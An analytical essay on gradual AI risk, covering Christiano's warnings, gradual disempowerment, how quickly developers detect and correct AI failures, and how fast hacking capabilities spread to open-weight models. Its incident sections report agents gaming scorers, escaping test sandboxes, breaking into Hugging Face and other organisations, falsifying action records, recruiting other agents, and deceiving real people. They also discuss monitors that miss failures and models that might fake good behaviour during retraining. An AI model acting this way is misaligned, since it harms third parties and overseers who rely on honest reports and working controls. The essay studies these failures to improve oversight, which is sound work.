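In 2019 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, explained why people might recognise the harm very late. Machine learning tries many strategies and keeps those that score best on some measure, so it suits goals that people can measure quickly. A pension company can measure whether customers buy a product after talking to its AI adviser, but it would take 30 years to find out whether the advice was good for them. People also chase targets at the expense of what they want, but AI can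 search through far more ways of hitting a target. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) quotes Christiano's warning that this "could cause a slow-rolling catastrophe".

Suppose a city trains an AI system to reduce recorded crime. The system could send patrols to the right streets, or it could make crimes harder to report. If officials notice that the system has made the reporting form longer, they can penalise that trick. Training then favours tricks they haven't noticed. They might add a survey of residents, which works until the system finds ways to influence the answers. After many rounds, the remaining strategies are either real improvements or ones that officials can't distinguish from them.

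The system described so far only does what its training rewarded. Christiano was also concerned about a system that seeks influence for its own ends. Such a system would score well too, because good scores lead people to keep it and trust it with more. A high score therefore doesn't show which kind of system people have trained. If they give the most responsibility to the systems that seem most trustworthy, they may select for the ability to seem trustworthy.

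Some of these systems would fail in small ways, and people would correct them. Christiano pointed out that if people do this well, they might never get a medium-sized warning before a very large failure. Fire crews in the western United States had a similar problem, since they put out small fires while the fuel for large ones built up. Christiano thought the large failure would probably come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, when one malfunctioning system could set off others.

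One objection is that AI systems owned by rival companies would have little reason to act together, and that the most influential systems would lose the most in a general collapse. This is a good objection to scenarios in which AI systems conspire, but it's weaker against common-cause failures, since systems built on the same few models could fail together without coordinating.

In 2019 Christiano thought people would probably solve the problem well enough to avoid a catastrophe, but he now sounds much more worried. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years" (Wells 2026, *Driverless*). By a takeover he meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would make the decisions that matter, and that anyone who wanted to stop them would be as powerless as one person trying to stop the US military. He puts the risk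 for the coming year at about 10% (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). His explanation is close to the one he gave in 2019. He worries that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading (Field 2026, *'Sock puppets'*).

Christiano also expects AI itself to speed up AI progress, according to Nichols (2026), in *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says*. His present view is therefore gradual only in that it involves many steps, which may follow one another quickly. His percentages are one expert's judgement, but the mechanism he described in 2019 doesn't depend on them and would be dangerous whether it took three years or 20.

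Narayanan and Kapoor's best reply is that unreliable AI is bad for business. Customers leave, courts award damages and regulators withdraw licences, as they did with Cruise's self-driving cars. These penalties give developers a strong reason to fix any failure that someone can see and trace, including many cases of misalignment. A company whose AI agent steals from customers will want to retrain it or switch it off.

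Penalties do much less to prevent a fault that produces good figures. In the crime example, the city is the customer and its recorded crime is falling, so it would probably renew the contract. Penalties could also do harm if developers respond by training away the visible faults and leaving the hidden ones. The city could protect itself by checking the police figures against data the system doesn't control, such as the number of stabbing victims treated in hospitals. This downstream defence is cheap and worth having, but it works only while the hospital records remain independent of the system.

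### Ordinary security against an untrustworthy insider

In a related argument about security, the AI Futures Project agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that auditing and monitoring AI systems is important, especially while the systems are about as capable as people, because these controls buy time to find something better. It concedes that the controls might work indefinitely if AI stayed fairly limited and had little ability to act independently. But in 2025 it predicted that AI would begin improving itself within two to ten years and end up far more capable than people.

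To show why ordinary defences would then fail, the group borrows a joke from the computer scientist James Mickens. A good password protects people from common criminals, but it won't stop Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence agency. Organisations that face such opponents also check whether their staff are loyal. The CIA may have excellent computer security, but it still has to worry that an employee might work for Russia. Alignment is the equivalent of loyalty for an AI system.

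The point about loyalty is the strongest part of the reply because it applies just as well to an ordinary agent with a valid login as to a superhuman AI. But spy agencies know that their vetting sometimes fails, so they watch for leaks and limit what each employee can see. The comparison supports using alignment and control together rather than relying on alignment alone.

The two sides also disagree about how fast AI can learn to do important work. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, partly because companies had to expand road testing slowly to avoid endangering people. The AI Futures Project replies that teenagers learn to drive in a few months. It concludes that the delay came from how much data AI needed, and that future systems may need far less. Like Narayanan and Kapoor, it expects continuous progress rather than a sudden jump,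 but it forecasts a curve that becomes extremely steep, which would leave very little time between recognising a problem and losing the ability to fix it. Narayanan and Kapoor's 2026 revisions moved them slightly towards this view.

The AI Futures Project also rejects the idea that misalignment is "speculative" in a way that nuclear war isn't. Forecasters disagree about nuclear war too. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of the estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16% to 40%, and two groups of skilled forecasters differed tenfold on the yearly risk of dying in one. The Project compares neglecting speculative risks to how some people in early March 2020 dismissed the chance of a global COVID-19 pandemic because it rested on unproven assumptions.

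COVID-19 is a convenient example, and the group acknowledges that other scares came to nothing, such as the one over Halley's Comet in 1910. The group also reads Narayanan and Kapoor as advising governments not to focus on speculative risks, though they never say this outright. Narayanan and Kapoor do want governments to fund research into such risks. The two sides still disagree about whether to pay for more expensive prevention before the research is finished.

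### When institutions stop needing people

People who recognise a harm also need the power to reverse it. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this power comes partly from being needed. People influence governments and markets deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy. They also do the work and pay the taxes, so a government or company that treats them badly enough stops functioning. Kulveit and colleagues think the importance of being needed is easy to overlook, because every society so far has needed its people.

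AI could remove that dependence even if no system plans to take over. A company that insists on human decisions may lose to a competitor that lets AI decide faster and more cheaply, and a government that insists on them may fall behind other countries.

Taxation shows how this could happen. A democracy that gets 80% of its revenue from taxes on people's wages and spending would soon run short of money if most people went on strike, and it would have to negotiate. The government also relies on clerks, police officers and soldiers, who can refuse orders.

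Suppose that over 15 years, a country's companies replace most of their workers with AI systems, and taxes on AI companies' profits come to provide 80% of the government's revenue. Parliament pays everyone a basic income so that nobody falls into poverty. Many people may be better off, and nothing looks like a disaster. But a strike would now cost the government little revenue, and people depend on the government for their income. Kulveit and colleagues call this a shifted burden. Redistribution solves an economic problem by making people more dependent on the state, just as the state has less reason to listen to them.

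Next, the AI companies ask for priority access to electricity, which would raise household bills. Voters object, but the companies pay most of the taxes and can threaten to leave. Ministers rely on AI systems to assess the proposal and draft the law, and the police use automated surveillance to break up protests. Elections continue, but to regain their influence, voters would have to elect a government willing to give up much of its revenue and let other countries get ahead, and these losses would grow every year.

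The nearest real example is the rentier state, which is funded by income such as oil revenue instead of taxes on its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues say such governments can come to depend less on their citizens and can buy the loyalty of powerful groups. But Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one. That suggests strong institutions can survive a large income from elsewhere, although Norway still needs its people to work, pay taxes and staff the government.

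Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, describes another way a society could lose the ability to respond. In what she calls accumulative risk, many smaller harms weaken society until a shock that it could once have survived causes a permanent collapse. In her example, set in 2040, fake media have destroyed public trust, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and AI trading has made markets unstable. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, governments fail to agree on a response, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

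This is a thought experiment with assumed figures. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that today's world is much more connected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic shows that a shock can spread fast, but economies recovered from it, so it is weak evidence that a future collapse would be permanent.

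Many of the harms in Kasirzadeh's example come from criminals, governments and careless companies, so aligned AI would prevent only some of them. She wants strict central control, similar to nuclear nonproliferation, for the risk of a sudden takeover by superintelligent AI. For accumulative risk, she recommends a network of bodies that monitor different sectors and share what they find, so her account partly supports resilience.

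### Whether people could change course

The best answer to both accounts is that people would fight back. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that both accounts include only feedback that makes matters worse, while real societies also resist changes they dislike, through protest movements, political conflict and new laws. He expects the future to branch or reverse rather than slide in one direction. He doesn't think this makes the future safe, because fear of advanced AI could cause severe conflict before the technology itself does.

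Jedlička's criticism is partly unfair. Kulveit and colleagues do ask why people wouldn't notice the problem and stop it. They answer that companies can turn economic power into political and cultural influence, and that countries that hold back may lose out to those that don't. But neither they nor Kasirzadeh estimate how strongly people would resist, and without that estimate nobody can say whether people would act in time.

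A government's ability to change course depends heavily on alignment. If AI systems follow instructions, a determined government can order their owners to replace them with people, even if this is slow and expensive. If the systems are misaligned, the government may have to rely on them to plan the change, keep the electricity running and enforce the law, even as it tries to remove them. Christiano told the AI safety podcast AXRP (2021) that people would eventually be unable to reverse the changes, because they would have no alternative to the AI systems and the systems could clearly stop them.

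The talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* argues that the most likely danger is a world in which very few humans understand the most important fields. Taking the work back from AI systems could then require a generation of training, even if no system resisted.

### Disempowerment with aligned AI

The tax example did not require misaligned AI. The companies' systems made profits, the ministry's drafted the law and the police's helped keep order, all as their owners wanted. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions is "not sufficient" to prevent disempowerment.

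Alignment would still help, because aligned systems would stop when their owners told them to and could give honest warnings about how much influence people had lost. That would keep the loss reversible, but it would not give a company or government a reason to reverse it, especially if doing so meant losing money or power to a rival.

For this danger, premise 5 is wrong if work on the AI systems means making them do what their owners want. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) examines a similar scenario, in which AI displaces workers until people can't afford to live. It concludes that much of the risk management would have to happen downstream, by controlling how society adopts AI and making sure people's basic needs are met.

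Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of the economy and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. They would also consider requiring human oversight of critical decisions, taxing AI revenue, restricting what AI systems can own, and developing AI delegates that represent people's interests. They expect limits on AI's influence to be mostly stopgaps, because the more money a rule costs companies, the harder they will try to get around it. They say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

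Most of these measures act on the organisations that use AI rather than on the models, but they still have to come early. A law that reserves certain decisions for people is much easier to pass while the voters who want it still do most of the work and pay most of the taxes.

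## Whether AI failures are noticed and corrected in time

Trial and error can handle a gradual risk only if people recognise a failure and reverse it while they still can. Developers have published enough about the AI incidents of 2026 to show roughly how long this takes in practice. The check is whether

*d*₁ + *d*₂ + *d*₃ < *H*

where *d*₁ is the time from the failure until somebody detects it, *d*₂ the time from detection to disclosure, and *d*₃ the time from disclosure to a correction that lasts. *H* is the time in which serious harm could occur. A developer can start on a fix before telling anyone, but disclosure still matters because others may have the same fault. Anthropic began reviewing its own tests only after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into another company, according to Fortune (2026).

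*H* depends on what people are trying to stop. While an agent is attacking something, they may have hours or days to stop it before it does serious damage. After the attack ends, they may have months to fix the fault behind it before a more capable system with the same fault does something worse. A society can recover from missing the shorter deadline if the damage is small, but the damage will probably grow if it keeps missing the longer one.

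### The OpenAI agents that reached Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. It intended the agents to work separately and without internet access, and it ran them without some of the safeguards used in its products so that the test would show the models' full ability. Many of the 898 tasks may have been impossible, and there were 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat, found a way to exchange messages, and got onto the internet.

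Two researchers from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from the safety group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents did. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored so that they could fool the scorer. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and copied some private data. The attack didn't help them fool the scorer, because OpenAI's scorer didn't make the check they were trying to get around.

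OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and found cases of forbidden internet access. The leaders who handled the next incident didn't know how significant this was.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to the cybersecurity test and advised that the test could continue.
- On 4 July, the agents' activity crashed an internal service. The security team closed the weaknesses it knew about, and testing resumed on 7 July. The agents were back on the internet the next day.

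Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems. According to OpenAI's technical report, OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a worried customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. On 19 July, another alert led OpenAI to its own agents. It connected them to the Hugging Face break-in on 20 July and disclosed this publicly on 21 July. Hugging Face had therefore disclosed the attack before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible.

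By 25 July OpenAI had stopped all use of the model behind most of the attack. It now requires automated monitoring of its stronger models' written reasoning whenever they use tools in training or tests. After the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in, but it made this estimate after it knew what to look for. The company already had such monitoring in July but wasn't running it on these tests. Wijk and colleagues did not examine how OpenAI investigated the incident or how it plans to prevent another.

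### Anthropic's incidents

Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs and on 30 July disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that the models had been told they were in a simulated exercise with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the connection open. According to IT Brief New Zealand, Anthropic had contacted two of the three organisations by the time of the disclosure, and neither had noticed anything.

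The search missed a fourth case, from January. Anthropic found it in August, while gathering records for METR, and disclosed it on 9 September. Nobody interrupted the model. SecurityWeek reports that the session ended only when the model used up its computing budget.

An outside tester, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), caught another failure. It had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a cybersecurity exercise, and in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) recounts that AISI published its findings on 4 August. KRDO, an American broadcaster, reported that AISI said it had never before seen such severe unprompted deception of a real person, but that there was no evidence of real-world harm.

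Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, describes much milder failures. In most of them, Claude worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. In the best-known case, Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July, the model landed on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders and submitted a form suggesting that it might have information about one of them.

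Anthropic took about two months to spot the false tip, according to Loupia's *Anthropic coupe l’accès à Internet de ses IA pendant leurs tests* (2026). The company told the police on 7 October, more than 11 weeks after the event. Officers then found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that it had never reached them, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic has since cut off internet access for its internal evaluations and is changing how it trains its models.

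A downstream defence that stops a failure from doing harm without drawing attention to it can delay the discovery of its cause. The spam label was a defence of this kind. It worked, since no detective wasted time on the tip, but it also meant that nobody in Philadelphia had a reason to ask where the tip came from.

| Incident | How long the activity lasted | Failure to detection | Detection to disclosure | Disclosure to lasting correction |
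|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents exchange messages and reach the internet, from 12 May | About 7 weeks, until the July outage | About 2 weeks | 2 to 3 months | Unknown; the first fix failed within days |
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face, 11 to 13 July | About 3 days | At most 5 days for Hugging Face, 8 for OpenAI | 2 days for OpenAI | Unknown |
| A Claude model breaks into outside systems, January | 10 to 34 hours | About 7 months | Less than 6 weeks | Unknown |
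| A Claude model sends police a false tip, 18 July | One form | About 2 months | About 3 weeks | Unknown |

Detection was far too slow compared with the speed of the break-ins. Anthropic learned of the January run months after it ended. The attack on Hugging Face had faded by the end of 13 July, six days before OpenAI's alert. It faded largely because many of the agents' runs had ended and the agents had learned little about the scorer from the attack. OpenAI interrupted a later attack on its own research systems, but only after agents had gained full control of one computing cluster.

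Anthropic also found the January case after the longer deadline. By then, Claude Opus 4.7 and the much more capable Mythos 5 had broken into real systems during tests built by the same partner. If someone had noticed the open internet connection in January, Anthropic could probably have prevented those incidents.

Disclosure went better. Anthropic published its first three cases within nine days of OpenAI's announcement, and by October it was reporting failures that had done almost no damage. Nobody can fill in the last column yet, because a correction has lasted only if the failure doesn't return in more capable models.

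### The continuity hypothesis

The delays matter less if early failures are always small. According to the continuity hypothesis, AI systems will show dangerous behaviour while they are still too weak to do great harm or to hide what they have done. Society can then treat each small failure as a warning and improve its defences.

Kapoor and Narayanan think the incidents of 2026 fit this pattern. The agents were bad at hiding what they did, and their behaviour became widely known while they were far from causing serious harm. Kapoor and Narayanan add that the public reacted fiercely even though the harm was fairly small, which matters for their argument because a warning is useful only if someone responds to it.

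Much of the evidence supports the view that AI failures can be noticed early. OpenAI's agents wrote openly in their reasoning about cheating and about deceiving the scorer. Anthropic concluded that its models had shown recklessness and a habit of interpreting evidence in whatever way justified carrying on. It had described milder forms of both faults in earlier reports on its models, as the hypothesis that risks build up gradually predicts. However, Anthropic's checks before release did not show that the problem had become this serious, so people can know about a fault for months and still misjudge how far it has progressed.

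One objection is that people can count only the failures they notice. Suppose there are 50 clumsy failures and 50 skilful ones, and that people detect 90% of the clumsy ones but only 10% of the skilful ones. They will then know of 45 clumsy failures and five skilful ones, and conclude that 90% of AI failures are easy to spot, when the true figure is 50%. The continuity hypothesis predicts a record full of clumsy failures, but people would also see such a record if they were missing the skilful ones.

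Searching for failures is a better test than waiting for them to surface. After finding the January case, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million records. An automated first stage picked out 9.2 million of them for Claude to review. The search found the four known break-ins again and nothing else as severe.

Ecologists have a method for estimating how many animals two surveys both missed, and it shows how much this result is worth. If one search finds *a* cases, another finds *b*, and *m* cases appear in both, the total is roughly

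*N* ≈ *ab* / *m*

Anthropic's first search found three break-ins, and its wider search found those three and one more. The resulting estimate of 3 × 4 / 3 = 4 break-ins, with none still hidden, is unreliable because the formula assumes that the searches were independent, and these were not. Anthropic already knew about the fourth case when it designed the wider search, and it used AI to read the records both times. Both searches could have missed a kind of failure that AI reviewers tend to overlook, which would be a common-cause failure.

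Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event, and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 break-in. The model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, and the monitors reached the same conclusion. Some of OpenAI's agents tried to alter the records of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications in roughly 7% of the records they evaluated. In the cases they saw, the agents were trying to fool the automated scorer, not human investigators, but a more capable system could use the same skill against either.

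None of the long delays seems to have happened because an AI system successfully hid what it was doing. OpenAI's staff saw the warning signs and underestimated them. Anthropic hadn't looked at the right records, and the false tip came from one of its weaker models, which had no apparent reason to conceal anything. This is partly encouraging, because companies can fix inattention fairly easily. But it is also a reason to doubt that they would have caught a system that hid its actions well.

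One of the investigators wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the Hugging Face attack was a major warning shot and might be the last. A single severe failure with no milder one before it would be strong evidence against the continuity hypothesis, but by then it might be too late to change the policy that relied on that hypothesis.

### Whether corrections last

OpenAI's repair in early July worked for about two days. The security team had blocked the routes it knew about and, as a side effect, erased the agents' message board. The models had already trained while the board and the internet connection were available, and OpenAI believes this training may have reinforced their habit of looking for such routes. When testing resumed, the models found new routes. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain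 control of an internal system. Switching off the original model would not have removed that material.

Later corrections have been more thorough, but they also take longer. According to OpenAI, some of its research was slowly resuming under new controls in late August, while other work still needed upgrades. The company was also expanding training that rewards models for stopping or asking for help when a task is impossible, and building training that teaches them to distrust unauthorised instructions. It warns that future incidents may not resemble this one, so these fixes could work and still leave other faults in place.

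Anthropic rebuilt the situation in which Mythos 5 had misbehaved and tested newer models in it. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about applying the figures to real systems. Even if the figures do apply fully, the correction removed somewhat more than half of the behaviour.

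A lasting correction also depends on identifying the cause correctly. In July Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. By September it had concluded that it had relied too much on what the models wrote. When its researchers edited the Mythos 5 record to make it clearer that the systems were real, the model mostly continued, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Closing the internet connection would have prevented the original incidents but would not have made the model less reckless.

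Kapoor and Narayanan believe known methods of controlling agents would have prevented the July attack on Hugging Face, though they expect those methods to need heavy investment as agents improve. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), researchers say better security alone won't prevent similar incidents. These positions are compatible, because good security could have stopped the July attack and still fail against next year's models if the models' underlying behaviour doesn't change.

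Cheating can also spread from one agent to another, which makes it harder to correct. OpenAI describes an agent that was going to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's system but paused after recognising that it shouldn't. Another agent then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as permission and carried on.

Objections from other agents had only a limited effect on the attack. It continued even though some agents declined to take part, one rejected a plan to email a dataset's owner under false pretences, and some took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data.

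Wijk and colleagues found that more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the main attack quickly joined in, even though agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task. Many agents on the board were already looking for ways to cheat, so agents with ordinary tasks might be harder to recruit. But where cheating spreads, a developer that catches one agent also has to find the others that saw what that agent did, and *d*₃ can't end until the developer has found them.

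Retraining is the usual way to correct a model's behaviour, and it works best if the model doesn't try to influence the result. The agents in the Hugging Face attack reasoned at length about how they were being scored and tried to make their results look legitimate. A more capable model might reason about its own retraining in the same way.

Such a model might behave well in training so that training would leave its goals unchanged. Its developer would see the failure disappear and record a successful correction. The incidents of 2026 don't show this happening. Anthropic found no evidence that the models in its four break-ins had goals beyond the assigned task or tried to evade oversight. But a model's written reasoning isn't fully reliable evidence of why it acts, as Anthropic learned with Mythos 5, so a developer can't rule out this kind of deception just by reading that reasoning.

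### What would count as passing

Developers failed the check in 2026, but the incidents did limited damage. To pass, they would need to show that they could also cope with a more dangerous system. For break-ins and similar failures, a reasonable standard is that the developer notices before the victim does, while the activity is still going on, and can stop it within minutes or hours. The developer should also warn affected organisations within days. The correction should then hold for at least the next generation of models, in tests that someone outside the company designs and that the models can't easily recognise as tests.

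Developers have started to build tools for noticing failures. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a system the company now has that blocks an agent's attempt to escape a test, ends the task and alerts a person. Combined with OpenAI's 30-minute rule, this could cut detection time from weeks to minutes for the failures that the monitors recognise. To find out what the monitors miss, a company could plant artificial failures among its records without telling the monitoring team. If the team found 19 of 20 planted cases, people would have some reason to trust its report that there were no real failures, at least of the kinds planted.

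Noticing and correcting AI failures in time also requires counting them properly. METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. According to The Decoder, it wants companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the underlying causes of the most serious ones. Without a common log, it is unclear whether a rise in reported incidents means that AI systems are behaving worse or that companies are looking harder, and both could easily be true in 2026.

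### Slow institutional harm

Even a company that passed this check for break-ins could fail it for harm that builds up slowly inside institutions. A break-in crosses a boundary set in advance, and it has a victim, a date and usually a record of each step. Investigators at OpenAI, for example, could read more than 1,000 complete transcripts. When a welfare office hands its decisions to an AI system, every step is authorised, so there is no rule violation to set off an alarm.

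The harm may also be smaller than the ordinary variation from year to year. Suppose the office wrongly decides 5% of its cases, and that after it adopts AI, the error rate creeps up by 0.3 percentage points a year. Auditors check 1,000 random cases annually. With a sample of that size, chance alone moves the measured rate by up to about

1.96 × √(0.05 × 0.95 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0135

or 1.35 percentage points in either direction. The true rate would need four and a half years to move outside that range. Checking 4,000 cases a year would halve the range and cut the delay to a little over two years. Auditors could also look for a trend across several years, which would help somewhat. But they would still have to work out whether the AI system caused the errors or whether the cases had become harder, and by then the office might have replaced the system several times.

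Lost skill is harder still to detect, because it does no visible damage while the AI system works. The office's error rate could even fall as its staff forget how to decide a case. The loss would show only when the system failed or somebody wanted to replace it, and *d*₁ would include all the years until then. An office can shorten that delay by switching the system off for a day every few months, giving the staff a sample of real cases, and recording how many they decide correctly.

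## Whether defences can be built faster than dangerous capabilities spread

A welfare office that slowly loses its skills may get no warning, but defenders against misuse often get one during the adaptation buffer, the period before a new capability becomes widely available. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, explains in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) why such buffers exist and how to use them.

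The buffer is temporary because matching an existing model gets cheaper very quickly, even though training the world's best model gets more expensive over time. Toner writes that a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later. She therefore doubts that anyone can permanently stop the spread of a fixed capability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid. She would rather delay its spread and use the time to build defences.

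Developers can allow more time to build defences by keeping a new model private for longer. Researchers can also forecast a capability so that preparation starts before it arrives. In 2025 Toner thought forecasters could already foresee models that help novices make known pathogens. Her suggested defences include screening DNA orders, stockpiling protective equipment and developing a universal flu vaccine.

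Cyberattacks are the best test of the idea, because researchers have measured both how fast the capability spreads and how fast defenders respond. They are also a fairly favourable test, because a software company can send a fix to millions of computers overnight, whereas a new vaccine takes months to make and distribute. If defenders can't keep up in cybersecurity, they may do worse against biological weapons, although a biological attacker also needs materials and a laboratory.

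### How far behind open-weight models are

Criminals can use an open-weight model without the developer watching them, so the lag between closed and open-weight models is a reasonable measure of the buffer for building defences. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counts the days since a publicly available closed model first matched an open-weight model's score. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights were released on 4 November. It was still the best open-weight model on 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days.

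The lag in cybersecurity looks longer. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) measures it with an index that the research group Epoch AI builds from many cybersecurity tests. According to *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026), the leading open-weight model in October, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160. That put it between two OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). The best closed models had reached 171. Some of the scores are based on only a few tests.

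The estimates of three months and six or seven months differ partly because of when the researchers measured the gap. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in mid-August and planned to publish the weights two weeks later, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). By then, the model would have been about five months behind. Epoch AI's figure also predates the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights, so the two estimates describe different models.

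Developers' training choices also affect how well a model can hack. Moonshot says it removed material about cyberattacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training before the open release. On the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained with that material solved 90.5% of the tasks, the released version 81%, and the previous model, Kimi K3, 33.3% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). Z.ai, by contrast, trained GLM-5.3 to find flaws. A model that is three months behind in general can therefore be much further behind in hacking, or hardly behind at all.

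The measured lag also depends heavily on the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on LessWrong, found a lag of eight to ten months on tests with private questions but only four to six on public ones. One likely reason is that developers can tune a model to questions they have seen. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at four months on short hacking tasks and nearly seven on long simulated attacks against whole networks. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025.

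For planning, about five months seems a reasonable estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, compares a model whose weights came out in November with a closed model from June. The two models performed about equally well on three new simulated networks. AISI concludes that the gap has broadly held since July, while the capability anyone can download has risen.

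Attackers also pay less once a capability spreads to open-weight models. A long simulated attack cost AISI about $85 with either of two closed Claude models, an estimated $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model did not get as far. Open-weight models also have weaker safeguards. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The researchers work for Anthropic, which sells competing closed models, but AISI also found that safeguards hardly hindered its tests of earlier open-weight models.

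Toner worries that someone could discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would leave defenders no buffer. A milder version of this already happens when users let a model work for longer. The Decoder reports that one OpenAI model could handle hacking tasks that take a human about three hours when it was allowed two million tokens (the small units of text a model processes), and tasks that take more than ten hours when it was allowed ten million. An attacker with an open-weight model and enough money could try the same without waiting for a new release.

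### How many systems get patched in time

Five months helps only if defenders can do enough within it. Suppose that half of the systems still vulnerable to a flaw receive a patch in every period of *h* months. After *t* months, the share still exposed is

(1/2)^(*t*/*h*)

If *h* is two months, 35% of systems are still exposed after three months and 12.5% after six. If *h* is six months, the figures are 71% and 50%. How quickly defenders patch therefore matters at least as much as whether the buffer lasts three months or six.

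The 2024 *Data Breach Investigations Report*, by the telecoms company Verizon, found that organisations took about 55 days to fix half of the software flaws on a US government list of those that attackers were already exploiting. This is close to the faster of the two examples.

| Time to patch half of the remaining systems | Still exposed after 3 months | Still exposed after 6 months | Still exposed after a year |
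|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months (example) | 35% | 12.5% | 1.6% |
| 6 months (example) | 71% | 50% | 25% |
| 55 days (Verizon's measurement) | 32% | 10% | 1% |

The formula's figures in the last column are too optimistic. Verizon found that about 8% of the flaws were still open after a year, roughly eight times what steady halving predicts. Organisations that patch quickly soon drop out of the count, leaving those that patch slowly or never. Defenders also had an unusually strong reason to fix these flaws, so other flaws probably take longer to fix.

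Many of the places where an attack would hurt people most are slow to adapt. A hospital can't change its practices in a week the way a ransomware gang can, as a critic of open releases points out in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. A security specialist quoted in SecureWorld's *Alert* expects cheap AI to do the most damage to industrial control systems, security cameras, door locks and heating systems. The owners of these systems seldom patch them and often don't know exactly which devices they have.

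A longer buffer before a model's release does little for organisations that are slow to patch. Suppose 90% of systems belong to organisations that halve their exposure every month, and 10% to organisations that need two years to halve theirs. After three months, about 20% of all systems are still exposed, and after six months about 10%. The extra three months almost eliminate the fast group's exposure but reduce the slow group's only from 92% to 84%. A hospital would gain more from having someone install its patches, or from disconnecting old equipment that nobody can patch, than from a further delay in a model's release.

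Patching also creates a danger, because a published fix shows attackers where the flaw was. Working backwards from a fix to an attack used to require rare skills. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) tested GLM-5.3 on security fixes that the Firefox browser's developers had published but not yet sent to users. The model built working attacks on six releases for about $1,000 each. A victim would have had to click only once. This was a controlled test, but Firefox has more than 200 million users, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

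According to Anthropic, researchers who find a flaw conventionally keep the details secret for 90 days, or for about 45 days after a patch comes out. At the pace Verizon measured, more than half of the affected systems would still be exposed when those 45 days ended. Until recently the secrecy gave slower users some protection, but it gives them much less when anyone can have a model study the patch on the day it appears.

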